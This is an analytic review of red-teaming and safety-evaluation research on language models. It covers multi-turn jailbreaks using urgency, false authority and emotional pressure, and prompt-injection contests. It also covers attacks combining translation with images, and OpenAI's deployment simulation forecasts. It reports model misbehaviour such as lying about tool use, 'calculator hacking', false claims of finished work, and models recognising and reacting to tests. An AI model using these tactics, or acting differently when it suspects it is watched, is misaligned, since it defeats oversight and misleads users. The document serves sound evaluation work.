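The first message was always the original request. In the frozen version, GPT-4o-mini had written the three follow-ups in advance, using urgency, then a false claim of authority, then emotional pressure. In the reworded version, a model kept the same tactics in the same order but rewrote each message after reading the target's reply. In the live version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole conversation and chose its own tactics. GPT-4o-mini also scored every response on a five-point scale, and 3 or more counted as unsafe.

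| Target | Follow-up messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Frozen | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Each figure is the share of conversations with an unsafe response at that turn, so the rates don't rise simply because the attacker has had more tries. Rewording the frozen messages made almost no difference by the fourth turn. The live attacker's rate was about 20 percentage points higher than that of the frozen messages, and with 466 conversations that gap is far too large to be sampling error.

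Sheoran and Hao conclude that choosing the right tactic matters much more than polishing the wording, but their own analysis of the messages makes this less certain. At the second turn, where nearly all of the live attacker's gain occurred, 238 of its 466 messages (51%) were generic restatements of the request with no particular tactic. The live attacker may have done better because it wrote a more effective kind of message, whether or not it adapted that message to the reply. Replaying its messages to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini would help show whether adapting to the reply mattered.

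Using GPT-4o-mini as both attacker and judge is another weakness, since a model may score conversations it helped write too leniently. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the frozen messages too, so any leniency is more likely to distort the overall rates than the gap between frozen and live attacks. The cutoff also affects how alarming the results look, since only 38 of the 466 responses (8%) at the fourth turn of the live attack got the top harm score.

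### Two models that looked alike at the first turn

On the original requests, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unsafe rates of 34.8% and 31.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fourth turn against the same live attacker, the rates were 78.8% and 4.1%, a 19-fold gap. In a single-message test, the two models would have looked about equally safe.

Claude seems to have treated the attacker's persistence as a warning. It explicitly identified the manipulation in 0.9% of its responses at the first turn and 38.8% at the fourth. Recorded conversations can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reject attempted frauds. Its score is the share of frauds a model has rejected by each round, averaged over the rounds. One model scored 0.775 when it saw only the fraudster's final message and 0.847 when it received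 the recorded messages round by round. It also rejected 36% of harmless recorded conversations, so some of this caution was indiscriminate.

Claude's 4.1% was measured against one attacker, and a different attacker did better. When Sheoran and Hao had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attack a copy of itself, the unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% against GPT-4o-mini.

What happened after that is unknown because the attacking Claude often refused to attack. It refused in 7.9% of conversations at the second turn, 32.2% at the third and 53.9% at the fourth. The program did not check for refusals, so it passed each one to the target as though a user had written it. A target is unlikely to give dangerous medical advice in reply to a statement about not wanting to manipulate anyone, and its harmless response then counts as evidence of safety. The recorded unsafe rates of 27.7% at the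 third turn and 33.7% at the fourth therefore do not measure the target's robustness. Sheoran and Hao treat only the second turn as valid, and even that turn's rate probably slightly understates the attack's effectiveness.

### Fifteen rounds against targets without memory

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave live attackers more time, up to 15 rounds per contest. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a routine job while an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one, the model decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target in 945 contests. For most scenarios, a program rather than a model judged success by checking specific fields of the output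 for a forbidden decision or piece of information.

In the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the target. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude, 11.1% against GPT-5.4 and 19.0% against Gemini, according to Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference. Their revised paper gives 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. That amounts to 13 fewer successful contests, the same number that ended early on an event the revised check doesn't count as a success.

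The attacker kept a record of every earlier attempt and reply, but each new message reached the target in a fresh session with no memory of previous rounds. The 15 rounds were therefore more like 15 separate conversations than one continuous conversation.

Some of the increase could come from having 15 attempts. Only 3 of the 945 first rounds (0.3%) succeeded. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed in about 5% of contests, compared with the 11% observed. But three successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.9%, which is within the 95% confidence interval, the expected figure would be about 13%.

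A separate experiment gives better evidence that learning from replies helped. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see that history won none. The scenarios somewhat favour this result, because Jain and colleagues had revised them so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

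They also tested targets that could remember the attacker's earlier attempts. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against targets without memory and 17 of 54 against targets with it. Those instructions were written for a target that forgets, which could have put the attacker at a disadvantage. But when the instructions were changed to account for the target's memory, attacks succeeded in only 8 of 54 contests. In these three scenarios, then, targets with memory were harder to fool, and the main results come from targets without it.

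### How much of a successful conversation is necessary?

An attack recorded over five turns may not need all five to work again. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) measured this with query replay. The researchers removed attacker messages from the beginning of a conversation and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, to the same model in a new conversation. The model wrote new replies, and a judge scored the result.

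Suppose the original attack reached a score of $v$ after $j$ messages, and replaying only the last $k$ of them gives a score of $\tilde{v}_k$. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score, within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$H = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \geq v - \epsilon\}.$$

In the boat conversation, the model might refuse when sent only the fourth message but give the folds when sent the third and fourth together. The effective horizon would then be 2, half the length of the original conversation.

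The researchers tested two kinds of automated attack, one that plans and searches during the conversation and one that uses a trained attacker. In successful attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged about 50% to 60% of the messages. In a larger test with 111 successful five-turn attacks, it averaged 51%. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only the last message.

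The attacker may still have needed the earlier turns. In the boat conversation, the user may have thought of mentioning a school play only because the chatbot had brought up children's crafts earlier. Once someone has written that message, a tester can send it without the conversation that inspired it. Wei, Lee and Erichson also distinguish recovering an attack from discovering it.

The measurement probably makes attacks look somewhat shorter than they are. A model may answer the same messages differently each time, so testing several lengths gives a short version several chances to succeed by luck. Attacks that can't be reproduced at any length have no effective horizon and are left out of the average. The researchers acknowledge that repeating each replay would give a firmer estimate.

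### Several turns or several tries?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that repeatedly sending single messages can work as well as multi-turn conversations, or better. They trained a small model to attack five open models, rewarding it when the target produced the behaviour they wanted. One version learned to write a single message and another learned to write two in a row. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the single-message attackers succeeded 77% of the time on average and the two-message attackers 35%. The two did equally well on one target, and the single-message version did far better on the other four.

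Part of the explanation may be that longer attacks are harder to learn, because when a two-message attack succeeds, it is unclear during training which message made it work. The researchers also suspect that their attacker initially favored direct requests over ones that first lead the target away from the subject. Their result therefore shows the limits of one training method, and a skilled person might still gain a great deal from a second message.

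Published success rates for multi-turn attacks also depend on how much searching the attacker can do and how success is judged. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five such attacks under common limits. X-Teaming succeeded on 56.6% of requests to GPT-5 when it could exchange up to 50 messages and start again with new plans, but on 31.8% with ten exchanges and no restarts. Another attack's success rate on GPT-5 was 71.1% by its own judge but 12.0% when three judges had to agree. The researchers also found that running one fixed strategy repeatedly, with random variation in the wording, eventually did about as well as running many different planned strategies, though each repetition was still a whole conversation.

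By contrast, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that recorded multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single messages written by the attack model ADV-LLM when each had one attempt. But each multi-turn attempt contained two to six messages, and the two sets of attacks came from different methods.

Counting attempts differently can reverse such a result. Suppose a single message succeeds 6% of the time and a four-turn conversation 20% of the time. With one attempt each, the conversation is more than three times as successful. If the tester instead allows 40 replies from the target, the attacker can send 40 single messages or hold ten conversations. Assuming independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are

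$$1-0.94^{40} \approx 92\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1-0.80^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

The single messages are now slightly ahead, so conversations can succeed more often per attempt and still be no better per reply.

Separating the attacker's learning from the target's memory of the conversation also makes the results easier to reconcile. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, learning from replies helped the attacker, while the target's memory made attacks less successful. The single-message attackers that Huang and colleagues trained had already learned from a few thousand of the target's replies, so they had the benefit of that learning without a conversation. Both results suggest that feedback from the target is often more valuable to an attacker than the conversation.

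This account explains GPT-4.1-mini less well. About half of the live attacker's second messages to it only restated the request, but its unsafe rate more than doubled from the first turn to the second. Repeating the request in a new conversation should have left the rate near 35%. Unless the restatements were much better worded than the originals, something about the ongoing conversation weakened the model's refusals, while the same kind of pressure made Claude safer.

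The studies are only partly comparable, and none compares attackers that learn, plain repetition and full conversations on the same requests with the same target, judge and number of replies. Some failures also occur only in conversation. For example, a model can't abandon a correct answer under pressure until it has given one.

### What replay is good for

Replay is most useful for checking whether a known failure still occurs. After fixing a failure, a developer can send the recorded attack to each new version of the model, which is called a regression test. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful attacks and replayed each one three times on each of their three models. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they came from, but in only 11.8% on the other two. A replay trial also took fewer model calls than a live contest, about seven compared with an average of about 28.

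A single failed replay doesn't show that a fix worked, since about a third of replays failed on the unchanged model. If every attack had the same 67.2% chance of working again, three replays in a row would fail about 3.5% of the time even without a fix. Some attacks are less reliable than that, so the developer should also replay the attack on the old version for comparison.

Comparing models by replay is fair only if the recorded attacks don't favour one of them. Of the 62 successful attacks, 38 came from contests against Gemini. Replaying the whole set gave success rates of 60.8% on Gemini, 19.4% on GPT-5.4 and 10.8% on Claude. When Jain and colleagues left out, for each model, the attacks that had originally succeeded against it, the rates fell to 40.3%, 7.3% and 2.7%. The order stayed the same, but a set collected from one model's failures will usually make that model look worse.

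Attacks written by people can transfer just as poorly. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed thousands of messages from a public contest where people competed for prizes by trying to get a simulated bank's AI agent to send money to the wrong recipient. On the levels where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, only 73 of 2,809 attacks (2.6%) worked on any of 14 current models, and only one worked on as many as five. Uchibeke sent each attack both as its final message alone and as the full sequence of messages. Sending the full sequence made one family of attacks, which used forged receipts, far more successful, but it didn't help most of the others.

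Those low rates show that the 14 models resist most of these particular messages. The messages were written in response to a different agent, so the rates don't measure how well the contestants would have done attacking these models live. Unlike a recording, a live attacker can follow up on a partial answer or drop an approach that isn't working.

Recorded tests also go out of date. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the target failed if it retracted a correct answer after a user wrongly challenged it. Fixed tests from February 2024 found failures in at most 1.4% of cases on four newer models, while attackers trained on each model succeeded 18% to 52% of the time. The newer models still had the weakness, but exposing it took different messages. On a second task, however, which checked whether models forgot a user's stated preferences, the fixed tests found more failures than the trained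 attackers on three of five models, though with only 20 test cases.

Testers can combine the two methods by using recorded attacks as starting points for a live search. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that adapts known test cases and uses each result to decide what to try next. The system found a higher rate of failures than plain replay on every target where the two were compared, and each new failure can become another regression test. The higher rate doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the system deliberately runs more of its tests on weaknesses it has already found.

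## Can replayed user conversations predict behaviour after release?

A developer can replay recorded attacks to check whether the attacks still work on a new model, but needs ordinary conversations to estimate how often the model will misbehave with ordinary users. OpenAI has millions of these conversations from ChatGPT, and in June 2026 it described how it uses them to forecast a new model's behaviour. It calls the method deployment simulation.

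### How deployment simulation works

The method is prefix replay with ordinary users in place of attackers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
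2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a judge model label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If a new version of the paper-boat chatbot gives the forbidden folds in 20 of 100,000 sampled conversations of any kind, the forecast is that it will do so at the same rate after release.

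OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but only ones in which earlier models misbehaved. It can show whether a model has improved on a known weakness, but its scores aren't rates of harm in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave hateful responses to 5.7% of the challenging prompts on that subject, compared with 0.039% of replies in real use. The choice of prompts can also make scores misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for avoiding hateful content, down from its predecessor's 94.3%, but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate offensive text, and its policies allow such translations.

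### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including harassment, help with violent crime, made-up facts and lies about using tools, with GPT-5 as the judge. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 after those models were released. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before its release, then revised them after improving the simulation but before looking at the real rates.

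Nine of the categories also had challenging prompts, which gives 27 cases across three changes of model. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16. The simulation was probably better, but the evidence comes from few cases.

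A forecast of the actual rate is more ambitious. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or about 7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
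| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast caught a threefold rise in lying about tools, which would be very useful to know before release. It also predicted that made-up facts would halve, but they became more common.

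Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. On the researchers' preregistered measure of error, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Developers most want to know about the large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them, so a developer still has to decide whether to believe a forecast of one.

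The simulation did better than challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and the overall comparison had a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the prompts' forecasts after seeing the real rates. The correction made the challenging prompts look better.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can reveal new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later ran the search on a simulation of that release. This is a single success with a fairly common behaviour,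 and the researchers call the evidence limited.

The same judge labels the simulated and the real conversations, so a forecast can match the measured rate even when both are wrong. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to the measured rate, almost as much as the entire rate measured for help with non-violent crime (11.4 per 100,000).

### The test environment or the borrowed histories?

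A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones that the new model will have. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on histories from its own conversations after release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's histories, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its simulated rate on its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the rate in real use. Then

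$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from borrowed histories, since the model and the simulation stay the same. The second is the error from the environment, since the histories now come from the right model. These errors can cancel, so if the old histories doubled a rate and the simulation halved it, the forecast would match the actual rate despite both errors.

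Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product. They have since fixed that software.

Conversations that use tools are harder to replay because a web search may return different results a month later, and a coding agent may need files that no longer exist. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.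 A separate model compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that the environment has improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. To forecast changes, it compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. But it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Anyone with the data can check a forecast after release, which is one of the method's main attractions, but only if the measurements stay the same until then.

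The conversations also change over time. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, although their own covered a longer period.

### Forecasts from public conversations

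Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error in predicting behaviour after release was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

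In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which covers five models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This is surprisingly accurate for predictions based on conversations two or three years old, but too rough for many decisions. The errors were much larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as calculator hacking and false claims to have finished the work. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had one or two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

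Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and some categories of behaviour are harder to judge without it. For example, a judge can more easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts if the reasoning shows them. In Williams and colleagues' test, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

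Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to expose dangerous behaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. Their judge was an OpenAI model, which may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. WildChat rates have been checked against real use only for OpenAI's models, so the forecasts may be worse for other companies' models.

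### Histories written with another model

These forecasts replay conversations that users had with an older model, so the new model may have to answer a message that its own replies would never have prompted. The new model may also copy the older model's habits, such as its tone or its willingness to help.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much this matters for ordinary tasks. They had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, and another model write the last one. For a first model $A$ and a second model $B$, the effect of the switch is

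$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \text{score}(A \to B) - \text{score}(B \to B),$$

so each model's baseline is its score when it wrote the whole conversation itself. With nine models there were 72 possible switches, and the researchers tested each on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

On the first benchmark, which asks questions about a passage, 16 of the 72 model switches had a statistically significant effect. On the second, which adds new instructions at each turn, 18 did. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark. Some switches raised scores and others lowered them. On the second benchmark, GPT-5 nano followed all the instructions 13 points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse after GPT-5 nano. Some of these differences may come from the first model's replies, since the score covers the whole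 conversation. On the question-answering benchmark, which scored only the last reply, the effects were at most about 4 points.

About 70% of the variation came from two properties of the models: how much a model's replies help or hurt the next model, and how easily a model is swayed by another model's replies. The second property was hardly consistent between the two benchmarks, so a developer can't measure it on one task and assume that it holds for another, let alone for safety, which Khraishi and colleagues didn't test.

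Switching between GPT-5 models had almost no effect on the question-answering benchmark. This fits OpenAI's finding that using conversation histories from another model caused forecast errors of at most a factor of 2.5, since those models were also closely related. A company that replayed another developer's conversations might see larger errors.

### Does the model notice that it didn't write the replies?

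A model might also recognize that it didn't write the earlier replies and behave differently as a result. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call this ability prefill awareness, after the practice of "prefilling", or writing part of a model's output for it. They distinguish detection, in which the model correctly says that someone inserted text, from resistance, in which it abandons the position in that text, whether or not it noticed the insertion.

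A model may reject harmful text simply because it is harmful, so the researchers used trivial preferences instead, such as independent or blockbuster video games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply. Of the three, the complete earlier reply is the closest to replay.

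When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that it had written. Detection was lowest for complete earlier replies. In 28% of those cases, the model returned to its own preference but still said it had written the earlier reply. A tester who only asked whether the model had noticed anything would miss this return to its own preference. These detection rates are probably minimums, since more explicit questioning raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%.

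Detection and resistance also have different causes. The Claude models detected inserted text more often when another model had reworded it, but they were hardly more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's own preference. Resistance may even improve a forecast, because the model then acts more as it would have in a conversation of its own. Detection is more of a concern if it leads the model to suspect that it is being tested.

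Some apparent detection came from traces left by the testing software. When Wang and colleagues reloaded conversations in Inspect, a common testing program, it added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed how often it denied writing the messages. Testers should therefore check the exact text that reaches the model, which may differ from what they see on screen.

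Results on realistic conversations varied widely by model and type of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 could often tell its own coding sessions from other models', but it did little better than chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. In a test where the assistant had already begun to do something seriously wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages 88% of the time, but the test included no messages it had actually written, so it's unclear how often it would have disowned those too. When the researchers simply asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never commented on the change. This is reassuring for replaying everyday chats, though a model could notice a change without mentioning it.

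### Evaluation awareness in replayed and purpose-built tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. It differs from prefill awareness, because a model could notice that an earlier reply isn't its own and still not suspect a test, or could suspect a test from the first message. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and, separately, for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

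| Conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Considers grading or oversight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The purpose-built tests were easy to spot, often because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a demand for a file with a particular name. Replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real ones. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so these figures don't show whether another model's replies would have revealed the test. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 did use another model's histories, and GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested in 2.7 per 100,000 simulated replies, compared with 2.2 per 100,000 in real use.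 Neither figure counts suspicion that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning.

Evaluation awareness may also increase during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model in one training run.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models respond to warnings and restrictions during long agent tasks, in tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when they know they are being watched. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest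 for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A purpose-built test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and a tester can't correct for this by assuming that the true failure rate is always higher.

### Rare failures and determined attackers

Random sampling finds common problems but misses rare ones. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. A product with hundreds of millions of users would produce such a failure regularly, and even a single case might be unacceptable if it helped someone make a weapon.

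Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then adjusting the measured failure rate to account for this. Suppose a failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, always among the 1% that involve dangerous subjects. The failure rate within that group is one in 100,000, so a sample of 500,000 risky conversations should contain about five failures. Multiplying the observed rate by 0.01 gives an estimate of the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows where failures are likely to occur. The estimate would miss failures outside the chosen group and those that depend on an ability the old model didn't have.

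The samples also leave out many of the inputs that jailbreaks use. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, and OpenAI excluded those with images or other media from its forecasts for GPT-5.6. The 2026 study also left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software and everyone who had opted out of sharing data for training. Attackers who want to hide their activity have good reason to choose one of these options.

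Any attackers in the sample were attacking the old model, and the simulation ends after the new model's first reply, so it doesn't show how they would adapt. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in OpenAI's early experiments, but those forecasts were for average use, where few people try to jailbreak the model. A new jailbreak can also spread quickly once someone publishes it, and conversations recorded before the release can't contain attacks invented later.

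## Do languages, images and multiple turns compound one another?

An attacker can combine translation, images and a long conversation. For example, someone could chat with the paper-boat bot in Zulu for a few turns and then send a photo of the question. If each change weakens refusals on its own, combining them could weaken refusals about as much as the separate results suggest, or much more.

Statisticians call it an interaction when the combined effect of several changes differs from what their separate effects predict. The changes compound if the combined effect is worse than predicted, and partly cancel if it is better.

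### What the separate effects predict

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests typed in English, 15% of the same requests sent as images, and 10% when they are typed in a second language. One way to predict the rate for images in the second language uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rate of 5% is odds of 0.053. Images multiply those odds by 3.35 and the second language multiplies them by 2.11, so if the effects are separate, the combined odds should be

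$$0.053 \times 3.35 \times 2.11 \approx 0.37,$$

which is a rate of 27%. If the tester observes 40%, the two changes have compounded.

The predicted combined rate depends on the scale. Images raise the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 15%, and the second language raises it from 5% to 10%. Adding the percentage-point increases predicts 20%, multiplying the rate ratios predicts 30%, and multiplying the odds ratios predicts about 27%. An observed rate of 40% would be compounding on all three scales, but 25% would be compounding on the first and partial cancelling on the other two. None of the scales is the correct one. Percentage points show how many extra harmful answers people would receive, while odds never predict a rate below 0% or above 100%.

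Chance is also a bigger problem than usual because the comparison involves four measured rates. With 200 independent requests in each condition, the gap between 27% and 40% wouldn't be statistically significant on the odds scale, mainly because the 5% rate is based on only ten unsafe answers. Reaching significance would take about 500 requests per condition.

### Pictures in seven languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested the effects of changing the language and presenting text as an image on three models. They machine-translated harmful requests from the public AttaQ dataset from English into Czech, French, German, Slovenian, Spanish and Valencian. They presented each request in four forms: as typed text, as an image of black text on a white background, and in each of those forms after a jailbreak instruction. They used three samples of 140 requests, and GPT-4o judged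 the responses.

They conclude that pictures raise success rates most in lower-resource languages, which is a claim about an interaction. But they ran no statistical test, and two separate effects could also produce the highest rates where they meet. Applying the odds method to their rounded averages for Slovenian, without the jailbreak instruction, gives these predictions:

| Model | English: text | English: picture | Slovenian: text | Slovenian: picture, predicted | Slovenian: picture, observed |
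|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 5% | 2% | 10% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 4% | 5% | 2% | 22% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 2% | 3% | 9% | 13% | 29% |

The result for GPT-4.1 mini is weaker than it looks, because a rate of 1% is about four responses out of 420, and rounding alone could move the prediction from 10% to 23%. Llama 4 Scout is much better evidence. Pictures made attacks on it less successful in English and more successful in Slovenian. Because the effect changes direction, the interaction exists on any scale, and it is too large to be chance even with 140 requests.

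The observed rate was above the prediction for all six translated languages on all three models. These 18 comparisons are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be, because each model's six predictions share the same English results. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 2% observed against 1.5% predicted for Spanish on Qwen2-VL. The link with low-resource languages is also weak. On GPT-4.1 mini, attacks using pictures succeeded 19% of the time in German, almost as often as in Slovenian.

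Translation errors probably don't explain the pattern, because the same translation appeared both as text and as a picture. Trouble reading the pictures probably doesn't explain it either, because that would tend to lower the success rate.

The jailbreak instruction and the picture didn't compound in the same way. On Llama 4 Scout in Czech, the instruction alone raised success from 4% to 16%, and the picture alone raised it to 19%. Together they raised it to 28%, below the 52% that the odds method predicts. On GPT-4.1 mini in Valencian, adding the instruction to the picture lowered success from 32% to 21%.

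### When pictures and translation don't compound

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test in English and Mexican Spanish. Red-teamers wrote 363 attacks, each in a text version and a version with an image, and professionals translated them. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success. If one group of raters was stricter about everything, that would affect both versions alike and mostly cancel out of the interaction between language and attack format.

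Their results show no general compounding on the odds scale. For images in Spanish, the success rate was below the prediction by about 1 percentage point on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.5%) and 3 points on Qwen Omni (34.8%), and above it by about 1 point on GPT-5 (12.0%) and 6 points on Pixtral Large (30.7%).

Ford and colleagues nevertheless argue that testers shouldn't treat language and type of input as independent. They have better evidence that language interacts with the choice of model and the type of attack. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish, so an English test would have picked out the wrong model for Spanish speakers. In English, role-play had 3.2 times the odds of success of an attack that added distracting noise, but in Spanish it had only 1.5 times the odds.

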